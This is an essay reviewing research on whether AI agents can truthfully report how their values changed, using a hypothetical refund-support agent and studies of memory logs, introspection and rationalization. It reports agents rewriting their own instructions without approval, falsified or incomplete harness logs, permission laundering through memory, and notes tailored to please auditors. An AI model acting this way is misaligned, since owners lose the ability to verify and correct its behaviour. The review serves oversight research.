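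Experiments on quantization show how much a point of comparison can help. Quantization stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, and extreme quantization makes the model's output worse. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, named after a condition in which patients fail to recognize their own impairments, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) asked four models whether their weights had been quantized. The models couldn't tell, even when they could reread their own text, but a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from their internal activity. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) likewise found that eight models did no better than chance at reporting temporary changes to their internal activity, although the information could be read from the activity of the two models probed for it.

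Izawa and colleagues then trained the unquantized models to spot text from quantized ones. The models stayed close to chance when given a single text, but picked out the text from the most heavily quantized version more than 85% of the time when they could compare texts from several versions side by side. The retrained support agent has no such comparison unless someone supplies its earlier replies.

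Outsiders can partly make up for the missing comparison. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025), Goel, Kim and colleagues made thousands of fine-tuned variants of one model, each with a known difference from the original, and trained an adapter that gets a variant to describe its difference. In one test on new variants with a hidden favorite topic, the descriptions averaged about 4.8 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with about 1.2 without the adapter. This is the closest thing so far to a model describing how it has changed. But people who have the original model must supply the knowledge of what counts as a change, and an adapter trained on one kind of change was useless for another.

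Shenoy and colleagues built a broader adapter that got models to describe two particular behaviors 22% and 26% of the time when training had added them to the original model, but only 8% and 10% of the time when the original model already had them. The adapter therefore seems to help models report departures from a reference point better than it helps them report what they are like. Models using it also often report behaviors they don't have. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), fine-tuning models to predict their own behavior also changed that behavior.

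### When there is nothing to read

The best evidence that models can sometimes report what training put into their weights comes from Plunkett and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. The researchers randomly set how much each character cared about five features, such as ceiling height, so that nobody could guess the preferences. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The training data contained 50 choices per character and never mentioned the preferences behind them.

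The researchers then asked the models, in fresh conversations, how heavily they were weighing each feature. The correlation between their answers and the preferences they used in their choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. When the original models answered the same questions, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. Common sense can't explain the difference, and neither can playing a familiar type of character, because no familiar type has these preferences. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected.

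Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open models and found that reports can lag behind behavior. Partway through training, the choices of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports matched its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. A company that questioned its support agent during this lag could get a wrong answer about a change that customers were already seeing.

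The smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose just as well but never learned to report accurately under ordinary training. In Google's Gemma 4, only the larger of the two models tested learned to report accurately, and it did so without the lag. Size seems to help, so the much stronger models of late 2026 may do better.

Atkinson and colleagues also looked at which parts of the network mattered for choosing and for reporting. In models that reported accurately, both tasks relied most on the same layer. In models that reported inaccurately, choosing relied most on a later layer. This is consistent with accurate reports drawing on the same stored preference that produces the choice. The preferences belonged to fictional characters, so a model may not have the same access to priorities it applies as itself.

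Correct self-reports may be rare after weight drift, but they are hard to explain as the agent repeating something it has read. When the note-keeping agent says that it now favors early refunds, it may only be repeating a line from AGENTS.md. The retrained agent has no description of its change in its context window. If it gives the same answer, and the version from before the training does not, the difference must have come from the weights.

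## The case that a readable record makes self-reports more trustworthy

The retrained support agent may describe its new generosity correctly, but its owner can't confirm this by reading the weights. The owner would have to run both the earlier model and the retrained one on a set of test requests. Checking the note-keeping agent's account takes much less work, and the case for trusting that account more depends on this difference.

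According to this argument, when an agent's weights are fixed, a change in its values is a change in the text of its memory or notes. Software can date that text and compare versions. An agent with access to the versions can cite the entry that changed, and anyone else with access can look it up. If the entry doesn't exist, has a different date or contains different text, the reader can tell that the report is wrong. This check doesn't require the agent to be honest or to have insight into its own workings.

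Asking for a citation also helps with tracking. The note-keeping agent and its twin, whose file contained "offer refunds early" from the start, may both claim that experience has made them more generous. If the owner asks which entry changed, only the note-keeping agent can produce one. The twin could invent an edit, but the file's history would expose it. False denials are just as easy to catch, because an agent that denies its priorities have changed has to explain why its instructions differ from last month's.

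### The refund report, claim by claim

Suppose the note-keeping agent reports that on 14 May it replaced "refund only when policy allows" with "offer refunds early", that it did so because refunded customers gave high ratings, and that it has refunded more freely since. This report contains six claims, and some are easier to check against a record than others.

| Claim | What could confirm or refute it |
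|---|---|
| AGENTS.md contained the old rule until 14 May | The versions from before and after that date |
| The agent made the edit itself | The transcript of that session |
| MEMORY.md already contained the lesson about ratings | The dated versions of MEMORY.md |
| Unrequested refunds became more common afterwards | The ticket logs |
| The lesson led the agent to write the rule | The transcript, in part, if the agent's reasoning mentions the lesson |
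| The rule is why the agent refunds early now | Nothing in the record; someone has to remove the rule and watch |

The claims about dates and contents leave little room for invention, and they also limit what the agent can plausibly say about causes. If it blamed a new company policy, it would have to point to the policy. If it cited a wish to build long-term trust, the absence of any mention of trust in the notes from before 14 May would count against that explanation, though less strongly, since an agent can have a motive without writing it down.

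So the argument establishes that most of the report could be shown false if it were wrong, and that the part that can't be checked against the record is fairly small. It doesn't establish that the whole report is true, and the uncheckable part includes why the agent's values changed, which is often what the owner most wants to know.

### What versioned memory stores keep

This assumes that the old versions exist. OpenClaw keeps only some of them unless the owner sets up git, but other memory systems save every edit automatically. Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* describes a store called Memory Bank, which saves an unchangeable revision whenever a memory is created or modified. If a model generated the memory from a conversation, the revision also keeps what the model extracted before merging it with older material. Developers can label revisions with the source of the information and restore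 earlier ones. An owner could therefore trace "refunded customers rate us highly" back to the tickets it came from, if somebody had labeled the revision with that source.

Lyzr's *Memory System* does the same job with git, so every write to memory is a commit that people can compare with earlier ones, audit or reverse. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a research system that records each write as an event in an append-only log. The system accepts undo requests in ordinary language, and after a rollback the agent has to behave as if only the restored memory existed. This would make it fairly easy to test the table's last claim, about how the rule affects the agent's behavior now.

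The guarantees have gaps, though. In Memory Bank, developers can switch revisions off for the whole store or for a single request, and revisions expire after 365 days by default. Deletion is a bigger problem for tracking changed priorities, because the system may delete a memory that it classes as invalidated by new information, and the revisions of a deleted memory stay readable for at most 48 hours.

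Imagine that the support agent had stored its owner's refund rule as a memory of this kind, and that the system took the lesson about ratings to invalidate it. Two days later, the old rule's history would be gone. The store would still hold a newer memory in favor of refunds, complete with a tidy revision history of its own. An agent that consulted the store in good faith could conclude that it had never followed another rule. (If the system had updated the old memory instead of deleting it, the history would have survived.)

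### Who else wrote it down

A reader who looks up a citation still has to trust whoever wrote the record. The harness, the software that runs an agent and calls tools on its behalf, usually also writes the log of the agent's run. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that produced it.

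Making the record tamper-proof doesn't solve this. The researchers gave aider, a coding agent, a hash chain, in which each entry's digital fingerprint depends on the entries before it, so any later edit shows. They then made aider write false records, leaving out the model's reply in 14 runs and inserting a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain passed its check all 28 times. Likewise, an unchangeable memory revision can't have been altered since it was written, but it may have been false from the start.

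This matters less than it seems to for the notes themselves. A saved version of AGENTS.md is a copy of the text, so there is little room for error about what the text was. Transcripts and ticket logs, however, are accounts of events and can leave things out. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, another coding agent, had dropped some of the model's tool calls from the log in 19 of 28 runs, with nobody interfering. The claims about what the support agent's files contained are therefore better supported than the claims about who edited them or what happened to the refunds.

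Three AI examiners named the fault an agent had worked on in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs when they had the agent's log, and in no more than 17% when they had only the finished code. But they were poor at noticing when a log was wrong. After the researchers altered one passage in some of the logs, the examiner that was best at telling altered logs from intact ones flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the intact ones.

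The researchers' test environment kept a separate ledger of everything that passed between the harness and the model. In one set of runs, comparing this ledger with the harness's log exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean logs. If an agent used notes, the ledger would also show them as the model received them, so an auditor would no longer risk blaming a line for a change in the agent's values when the software had cut that line before the agent saw it.

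### Reasons written down at the time

The word "because" is still the weak point of the refund report, and a guessing game shows why. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) gave two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten numbered options and asked them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When later asked which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten.

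The models had not made an earlier choice that they could recall. With its weights fixed, a model's state depends on the text it has processed, and the text up to the question was identical in every run. One run therefore could not have contained a hidden choice of 7 while another contained a hidden choice of 3. The model settled on an option only when it had to name one, and its explanations then followed whichever option it had named.

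In another version, the prompt included the line "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." The models now gave about 99.9% of their answer probability to option 8. When asked for the value at that position instead of its number, they gave the correct value in all 160 cases. When the prompt also supplied a reason for the choice, that the option was even-numbered, the models repeated it. Their answers also no longer changed under repeated questioning.

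The support agent is in a similar position. Whatever reasoning led it to rewrite the rule on 14 May left its context window when that session ended. If someone asks about the change in June, the agent must either find a reason in stored text or infer one from what it can see. An inferred reason may be correct, but only as an outsider's guess may be. If the agent had written its reason next to the new rule when it made the edit, it could retrieve that reason in June.

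However, Shkolnikov planted both the choice and the reason, so the models had never chosen option 8, for being even or for any other reason. They repeated the reason they were given, and would presumably have repeated a false one just as reliably. The result supports writing reasons down, but it can't show that the written reason caused the choice.

In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) studied a more natural case, in which the agent had made the decision itself. A coding agent running on Qwen3.8-27B was trying to stop text copied from a terminal program from picking up stray line breaks and spaces. It worked out in its reasoning that it could wrap the program's copy function. Then its context window filled up and the software compacted the history. Afterward, the agent built a workaround and told the user that the approach it had previously settled on was impossible.

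The researchers restarted the session many times from just before the compaction. The agent kept to its decision in all 15 runs with its full history. When the compaction preserved its visible messages word for word and let it query the original log, the agent kept to its decision in 24 of 35 runs. When a model wrote a summary instead, the agent kept to it in only 13 of 35. In 26 of those 35 summaries, the model wrote without qualification that the approach couldn't work, although the agent had concluded the opposite.

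Six of the agent's log queries returned its earlier plan from its recorded reasoning. The agent resumed the plan immediately after five of them, but the sixth came late, and the agent kept to the different course it had already taken. When the researchers removed the text explaining what the compaction had dropped and how to recover it, the agent still queried the log but never asked about its earlier decisions. So a recorded reason can restore a decision if the agent looks for it. The experiment measured whether the agent carried on as before, which is related to, but not the same as, whether it describes itself accurately.

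Reasons recorded on the spot can still be wrong. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a structured log in which agents record their reasons, acknowledges that the entries are self-reports and may be rationalizations. It compares them to doctors' case notes and judges' written opinions, which are also people's accounts of their own reasoning and which auditors still find useful. The comparison seems fair. A reason recorded on 14 May can't have been adapted to a question the owner asked in June. Auditors can also compare the reason with what the agent did. An agent that logs a plan to rule out a network fault should go on to run network checks, and an agent that cites ratings should have looked at them.

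In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to make the memories it writes to itself clear and respectful, and to keep any relevant approvals easy to verify. For the support agent, that would mean recording who had approved "offer refunds early". Nobody had, so an honest entry would have exposed the problem on the day it arose. Anthropic does not ask for a reason with every edit, however, and a model may fail to follow the request.

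### Hazel_OC's two audits

The best-known story of an agent discovering its own drift in its files comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. According to Live in the Future's *One AI Agent Rewrote Its Own Personality 12 Times in a Month*, an agent called Hazel_OC noticed a line in its SOUL.md that it did not remember writing. It began to compute a fingerprint of its configuration files at the start of each session and compare it with the previous one. Over 30 days it counted 14 edits, two by its human and 12 by the agent itself.

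Not remembering the line means little for an agent whose only memory is its files. The comparison of versions is what carries weight.

M-CARE's *Audience-Driven Shell Drift (ADSD)* (2026), one of a series of reports that treat AI agents as medical cases, describes a later audit with different numbers. Hazel_OC attributed 11 of 23 edits over four weeks to karma (Moltbook's score for popular posts), five to security problems, four to requests from its human, Ricky, and three to its own ideas. The two audits may cover different weeks, so both totals could be right, but outsiders cannot reconcile them because the files are not public.

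The agent's explanations for the changes are less reliable than the counts. According to the agent, an instruction about having opinions replaced "Be helpful and accurate" after an opinionated post scored three times the agent's average. It also attributes a line against performative helpfulness to a popular rant on the subject, and an instruction in Chinese about speaking style to bilingual posts that drew 40% more comments. Version control can confirm each edit and its date, but the link to a popular post is a guess from timing. "Self-originated" seems to mean that the agent found no outside trigger.

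The default SOUL.md that OpenClaw shipped in early 2026 may explain part of this history more simply. The lines about having opinions and performative helpfulness closely match sentences in that file. If Hazel_OC began with that template or later copied from it, the popular posts don't explain the wording and may not explain the edits at all.

M-CARE accepts that sorting the edits by trigger involves interpretation. As a remedy, Hazel_OC itself proposed tagging every future edit with its date and trigger, such as "karma" or "security". The tag would still be the agent's opinion, but the agent would record it at the time of the edit, when the relevant posts and scores might still be in its context window. If the earlier edits had been tagged this way, the agent would not have had to reconstruct 23 motives at once.

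Motives were also hard to determine when Hazel_OC reportedly gave its SOUL.md, its MEMORY.md and 40 daily journals to five different models and asked each to describe the files' owner. According to the AI-assisted podcast Neural Newscast, the models agreed that the agent was bilingual, presented as female and ran on a schedule, but one described a lonely character, another an ambitious one, and the others found grief, a calculated performance, and plain curiosity. Hazel_OC commented that it had no privileged access to its own motivations and couldn't say which portrait was right.

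The disagreement is suggestive but not conclusive. Asking for a character portrait encourages each model to pick a theme, and different themes can both be accurate, since someone can be lonely and ambitious at once. Each model also apparently answered only once, and the same model might have produced a different portrait the next time. Still, the portraits agreed on what the files stated outright and differed on what the models had to infer, and the two audits are also weakest on inferences.

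All of these accounts are second-hand. Live in the Future acknowledges that nobody has independently validated Hazel_OC's method. Another agent's activity log on ChatBotKit lists the post about 23 edits, with 439 upvotes, which is evidence that the post existed but not that its contents are true. A human may also have steered the posts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) argues that Moltbook agents are not fully autonomous, because their owners write the files that define what they believe and how they post. If karma did shape Hazel_OC's personality, it could have shaped the audits too, since this kind of confession was evidently popular.

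Agents of Chaos, the project in which Ash explained its "deflecting", shows that better evidence is possible. For the three agents shown in its public dashboard, *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), researchers published an analysis of 707 file edits over 22 days, including 71 writes to MEMORY.md. If one of those agents described its own history, outsiders could compare its account with the analysis.

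### Otto's notebook

A philosophical argument might seem to strengthen the case by making the notes part of the agent. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. Otto wants to see an exhibition, so he looks up the museum's address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is fine, recalls the address and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

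"The Extended Mind" lists four features that make it plausible to count the contents of Otto's notebook as his beliefs. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information in it, and he automatically endorses what he finds there. He also consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, though this feature is less clearly necessary.

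*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likens an agent's external storage to such a notebook, and files that load at startup fit the description well. The support agent cannot begin a session without AGENTS.md, and it usually acts on the file's contents. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) treats automatic endorsement as a design choice, since developers can build the use of stored memories into the agent's operation or leave it to the model to consult them. If developers build it in, the notes arguably count as the agent's own memory. The agent would then be remembering when it reports on refunds, not just reading about an agent with the same name.

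But an agent that automatically endorses its notes is poorly placed to criticize them. Clark and Chalmers also describe Twin Otto, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. He walks to the wrong street with the same confidence as Otto, and his trust in the notebook gives him no reason to stop. To ask whether "offer refunds early" belongs in its instructions, the support agent has to suspend that trust and treat the line as something somebody wrote on a certain date for a certain reason. It is then using the line as evidence about itself, much as its owner would, though it may be more lenient toward its own past choices.

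The agent seldom consults the change log, so the log hardly fits the notebook description. The current notes are therefore the best candidate for the agent's memory, while the log, which could reveal a change, is more like an archive about the agent.

Clark and Chalmers also consider explaining Otto's walk by saying that he wanted to visit the museum and that his notebook contained the address. They reject this as "one step too many" because the notebook is such a constant in his life that mentioning it adds nothing. The support agent's notebook changed in May, so the extra step matters in its self-report. An agent that has fully absorbed its notes might say, "Unhappy customers deserve a refund." If it instead says, "AGENTS.md has contained that rule since 14 May," the answer is less like ordinary remembering, but the agent's owner can check it.

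## The case that a readable record makes rationalization easier

When the support agent says its refund rule has been in AGENTS.md since 14 May, its owner can open the file and check. Sceptics accept this, but object that the owner usually wants to know more than the date, and that the agent's account of everything else is unreliable. An agent with a folder of dated notes will usually find something that looks like a reason for its change, where a model with no record would have to guess or admit that it doesn't know.

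### The reader the notes have shaped

Suppose the owner asks in June why the refund rule changed. At the start of the session, the software loads AGENTS.md, which contains "offer refunds early", and MEMORY.md, which contains the lesson that refunded customers give high ratings. The agent then opens the change log and finds that the new rule replaced "refund only when policy allows". Because the agent already has instructions to refund early, the edit can look to it like a sensible improvement. An agent still working under the old rule might see the same edit as a breach of its owner's instructions.

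The retrained agent is also a product of its own drift, but the note-keeping agent can build a defense from its notes, which came from the same process that moved it toward refunds. If it cites the lesson about ratings to support the rule, it is using one of its own conclusions to support another.

Restoring the old rule before questioning an agent may not make it a neutral reader of its own record. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) compared three versions of an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini. The first had a self-description that called for careful answers. The second had one that called for decisive answers with few caveats, plus memories of users who had rewarded speed and confidence. The third had the careful self-description but kept those memories. A judge model scored how decisive their answers were on five risky tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment. The versions scored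 2.0, 7.0 and 5.4 respectively, so about two-thirds of the shift remained after the careful self-description was restored. Five tasks is a very small sample, and the experiment measured how the agent acted, not how it explained itself. Still, an owner who restored only the line in AGENTS.md would be questioning an agent that had the lesson about ratings in its context window.

An agent shaped by its notes can still notice that it has changed. *Towards Human-Like Interaction* (2026) describes an agent that compared its earlier predictions with what it later did. In ten sequences that reviewers checked independently, it identified all seven reversals of choice and recognized that the other three had none. But it made some errors in reconstructing events, even where its explanation was coherent. The sceptics' argument is therefore weaker against an agent's report that it changed than against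 its explanation of why.

### Reasons that fit either decision

Even a reason that the agent recorded on 14 May, before anyone had asked for one, may be a poor guide to the decision.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, gave eight models factual questions along with a document that contained a wrong answer. The same model sometimes accepted the wrong answer and sometimes rejected it, depending on how the prompt presented the document, which produced 71 pairs of opposite conclusions. The reasoning behind opposite conclusions was nearly as similar (0.78) as the reasoning behind matching conclusions (0.82), while texts about unrelated questions scored 0.14. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 considered whether a man named Tsutomu Seki was a politician, it recalled both times that he was an astronomer, had helped discover a comet, and taught guitar. It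 then allowed that the claim could be true in one answer and rejected it in the other.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models because the measure mostly captures a text's topic, and two honest arguments about the same man would share most of their facts. GPT-4o's reasoning also changed when its answer did. But the result shows how a model can list relevant facts without revealing what decided its answer. The support agent, for example, could have written "Refunded customers rate us highly" in its reasoning just before deciding to keep the old rule.

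Notes can also obscure where an idea came from. In *XYEval* (2026), when a user gave agents misleading advice, the rate at which they presented the suggestion as their own ("I think...") more than doubled in both models examined. If a customer had talked the support agent into early refunds, the agent might record the idea in its notes as its own conclusion.

A model can mistake an agent's log of its actions for evidence that the agent had permission to take them. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, had one model keep a memory of who had authorized what in a simulated organization, while a second model acted on that memory. In one experiment, they followed each request in the history with a line stating what the acting model had decided. The memory-keeping models then created 171 permission records that cited only these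 lines, compared with four when the added lines had no content. Nearly all the errors that came in through these lines occurred because the memory keeper treated an order, a request for escalation or even a refusal as a grant of permission.

The practical harm was mostly a drop in the share of legitimate requests that the agents carried out, which ended 14.3 percentage points below the control. Unauthorized actions rose by less than three points. For self-reports, it is more worrying that all 171 of those records came with a source. A support agent that logged "issued early refund" in May could cite the entry in June as evidence that early refunds were allowed. Memory systems can also create a false basis for a report in other ways, such as recording a suggestion as a confirmed fact when the user never acknowledged it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) found that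 this happened to 86–100% of the unacknowledged suggestions that were stored.

### People who defend choices they did not make

Sceptics can point to a long series of experiments on people. In one by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned its position. They explained their choice by citing nonexistent differences between the pairs.

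In a 2005 study of choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues had people choose between two faces, secretly swapped the faces, and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps. When they missed a swap, many gave detailed and confident reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. People notice more of the reversals when the choice concerns their moral or political attitudes, but still only a third to a half of them at the time.

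*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts these studies and repeats the experiment with 50 people who chose the better of two chatbot responses, a routine job in AI development. On four of 20 trials, the next page showed the rejected response as the participant's choice, and the participant had to justify it. Participants noticed 9% of the swaps. One had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page showed the other response, which described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

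This is close to the support agent's situation in June. A person sees what appears to be a record of their own decision and explains the record. Some of the participants who missed a swap still gave reasons that fit the response they had actually chosen, so they had kept some trace of the original decision. The support agent has no such trace of its reasoning on 14 May. If the record is wrong and the agent finds nothing else on disk that contradicts it, the agent will have no basis for correcting its explanation.

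### Fifteen models with a false account of their choice

Wu also ran the experiment on fifteen models, and the results support both sides. Each model chose which of two responses was better and explained why. In the next message, the researcher calmly told the model it had chosen the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false account at most 1.5% of the time, far less often than people do. The other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

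The models had an advantage over the human participants because their first reply was still in the context window, where they could check it. Even so, in a pilot run, DeepSeek-V3 missed a false report of its own choice. It had called Response A unhelpful and repetitive and chosen B, but when the next message listed A as its choice, it praised A as focused, clear and relevant.

In another version, the models' first reply contained only the choice. This raised DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the false account from 1.5% to 51.7%. Acceptance also rose significantly in three other models, while six remained nearly perfect at rejecting the account and one changed in the opposite direction. So for some models, a written reason protects against a false story about the past, which favors a fuller record. If the support agent's notes contain only "offer refunds early", it may go along with an owner who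 misremembers why the rule changed, but the lesson about ratings and the date would give it grounds to object.

The models gave in much more often under pressure. In a third version, the researcher described the model's choice correctly, then called the other response much better and suggested that the model reconsider. Among the 13 models for which this version ran correctly, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. This failure differs from choice blindness because the models weren't wrong about what they had chosen, but gave it up even though the researcher offered no argument against it.

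An agent's account of its own change may be equally sensitive to the questioner. An annoyed owner who asks whether the agent has become too generous may get a confession, while a pleased one who asks what it has learned may get a success story. Both answers could cite the same genuine entry from 14 May. Wu's fifteen models included small and older ones such as GPT-4o mini, so the strongest models of late 2026 may be less easily swayed.

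### Work in the model's own turn

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, which the software labels as the user's or the model's. These labels strongly affect how a model judges its own work.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on tasks such as rating the correctness of a code patch or the risk of sending an email. In the baseline, the action to be rated appeared in a user's turn in a new conversation. In the other versions, the same action appeared in the model's own turn, and the model rated it in the same reply or the next one. Models often rated the action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own turn.

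The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen good patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 when the model rated a patch from its previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. The drop came mainly from inflated ratings of patches that didn't work. In a few cases, the effect was extreme. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline and 0 after leaking them itself. Letting models reason for longer did not reliably help.

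Telling a model "you wrote this" had very little effect. When a patch stayed in the user's turn and only the stated author changed, average ratings typically shifted by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. The bias was also much weaker when the text in the model's turn had come from another model. The bias seems to require work that the model itself produced, in the place where its own work normally appears.

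Google DeepMind researchers had found a related bias a year earlier. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, to choose between two latitudes for a city. The model then received advice, supposedly from another model, and gave a final answer. It changed its mind 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when the researchers hid that answer. Psychologists call this a choice-supportive bias. On an easy task, the model usually abandoned a visible first answer that the researchers had replaced with a wrong one, so it was not simply copying what it saw.

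The bias vanished when the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from a different model. It then changed the answer 33.2% of the time with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. This seems to conflict with the finding that stated authorship hardly matters. Perhaps a label can remove the bias but can't create it. Khullar and colleagues added a claim of authorship to text in a user's turn, where there was little bias to begin with, whereas Kumaran and colleagues told the model that an answer it would otherwise have treated as its own came from another model. The models and tasks also differed, so this is a guess.

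Gemma also gave contrary advice about two and a half times as much weight as the rules of probability justify. The same model can therefore keep an answer too firmly when nobody objects and abandon it too readily when somebody does, which is consistent with how Wu's models gave in under pressure.

### Notes that come from a file

Neither of these studies involved notes loaded from a file, so applying their results to the support agent is an inference. The software typically loads AGENTS.md as part of the agent's instructions, and a change log the agent opens with a tool comes back as the tool's output, so neither text is in the model's own turn. If the position of the text causes the bias, the agent in June should judge its 14 May edit with less bias than it did on the day it made it, and about as strictly as it would judge someone else's edit, even if the log names it as the author.

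This weakens the sceptics' case, since it suggests that pride of authorship is not the main danger, but it does not affect the argument from the drifted reader. The agent reads "Offer refunds early" as an instruction, and it may defend an instruction it is following whoever wrote it. The protection may also be brief, because once the agent has explained the change, the explanation is in its own turn, and answering follow-up questions means judging its own words. An owner may therefore learn more by asking the same question in several new sessions than by pressing for details in one.

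It is also unclear whether a new session makes a model a better critic. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Reviews in a new session averaged 28.6 on a 0-to-100 score that rewards finding errors and penalizes false alarms. A second review in the original session averaged 21.7, which was clearly worse. A single review in the original session averaged 27.1, and that difference could be due to chance. Song first reported that a new session was clearly better than the single review too, but withdrew that conclusion after finding one run whose records could not be verified.

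### What a citation adds

A false explanation does more harm if people believe it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on models' explanations of their own outputs, cites studies in which people often found such explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. Those studies covered explanations in general, not ones that cite a change log. A citation would probably make a false explanation more convincing, because an owner who looks up the date and finds it correct may also trust the reason given with it.

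A citation is evidence of cause only if the agent would have left it out when the cited text made no difference. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) applies this standard to suggestions from users. When a suggestion changed a model's answer, the model usually did not disclose it, and models sometimes credited suggestions that had no effect. After a model was trained to acknowledge influences in its reasoning, its reasoning separated influential suggestions from irrelevant ones with an accuracy of 0.74, but its final answers stayed at 0.50, which is chance. Training based instead on whether the answer would have changed without the suggestion improved the models' attributions, so the problem may be fixable.

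By the same standard, the support agent's citation of AGENTS.md is weak evidence of why it refunds early, because the owner can already see that the rule and the behavior match. *MemoSync* (2026) describes a tool for managing coding agents' memories that treats agents' citations of their memories with the same caution. Its display labels these citations "self-reported" and findings from a separate check "audit-found". In one example, the separate check found that the agent had broken a stored rule.

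Some agents write fluently about a development that their own records can't support. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, deployed a companion agent called Lita in the Slack workspace of nine colleagues for about a month. Lita kept a store of first-person entries on what it had noticed about itself, some of them about growth. Entries that repeated an earlier observation were supposed to merge with it and raise its confidence score, so that lasting traits would stand out from passing remarks. They never merged, because the software compared entries by splitting them into words at the spaces, and the entries were in Japanese, which doesn't use spaces between words. A planned weekly summary also never ran, because no part of the program called it.

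Before anyone discovered the fault, the first author had a model distill the store into a self-portrait and seven statements, including one that Lita felt itself changing and growing through its conversations. The author revised the statements and checked them against the store again. Four months passed before an audit of the code and write logs found the fault. The author had access to every entry and still did not notice that the process behind the reported growth was missing. Ikeda and Ishikawa leave open the possibility that Lita changed in some other way.

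The users were harder to convince than the sceptics' argument implies. Only one of the nine agreed that Lita was changing and growing. However, they rated its understanding of their interests at the midpoint of the scale, although the part of its memory that tracked those interests had discarded 73.6% of its observations. Ikeda and Ishikawa suggest that users can check an agent's claims against its behavior and their own experience, unless the claims are about its machinery. Similarly, the refund owner can use the tickets to catch a false claim about how often the agent gives refunds, but can learn little from them about why it does.

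A self-critical tone doesn't guarantee good judgment either. In a small case study, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three handwritten answers to their authors' ages, then revealed the correct ages and asked the models to explain their choices. One model cited its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations. It was also the least accurate of the six, with 23% correct, and the most confident, at 88%. It may have been right about the stereotyping, and it had more mistakes to explain than the others. But an owner who took its candid explanations as a sign of good judgment would have picked the least accurate model.

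### Notes written for an auditor

All of this assumes that the agent writes its notes for its own use. But the agent may know or infer that someone else reads them. OpenClaw's default SOUL.md contains an instruction to tell the user about any change to the file, and an owner may mention a weekly review in AGENTS.md. The agent could then write the reasons a reviewer would like to find.

Tallam argues that when people monitor some parts of an agent more closely than others, the monitored parts become "performance surfaces", even if the agent doesn't set out to deceive. Suppose the refund owner reviews AGENTS.md every Friday and reverses any edit that lacks a convincing reason. After a few months, most of the edits left in the file will have convincing reasons, whether or not those reasons had anything to do with why the agent made the edits. The file will also give the agent many examples of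 reasons the owner accepts.

Models may not need much encouragement to describe themselves favorably, since *Strangers to Themselves* found that their answers about themselves already lean that way. However, some evidence suggests that awareness of an evaluation changes little. When Cerruti and colleagues added cues to the prompts indicating that the models were being evaluated, the effects on the memory keepers and the acting models were small and inconsistent. But they measured whether the memory got permissions right, and a model has more room to please a reader when it explains its motives than when it records who approved a purchase.

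In Tallam's experiment, after the agent got its careful self-description back, an auditor who read only that description would have expected a cautious agent. But the agent's answers scored 3.6 for how well they matched the description, compared with 7.0 for an agent that had never had a different one. The agent's notes also contained memories of users who liked quick, confident answers, so an auditor who read all the notes could have found the likely cause.

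The agent can also tailor some parts of the record to an audience more easily than others. It writes its own reasons and lessons, so it can word them however it likes. But the refund system generates the ticket log, so the agent can make the log look better only by giving fewer refunds that the policy doesn't cover.

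## The case for having someone other than the agent read the record

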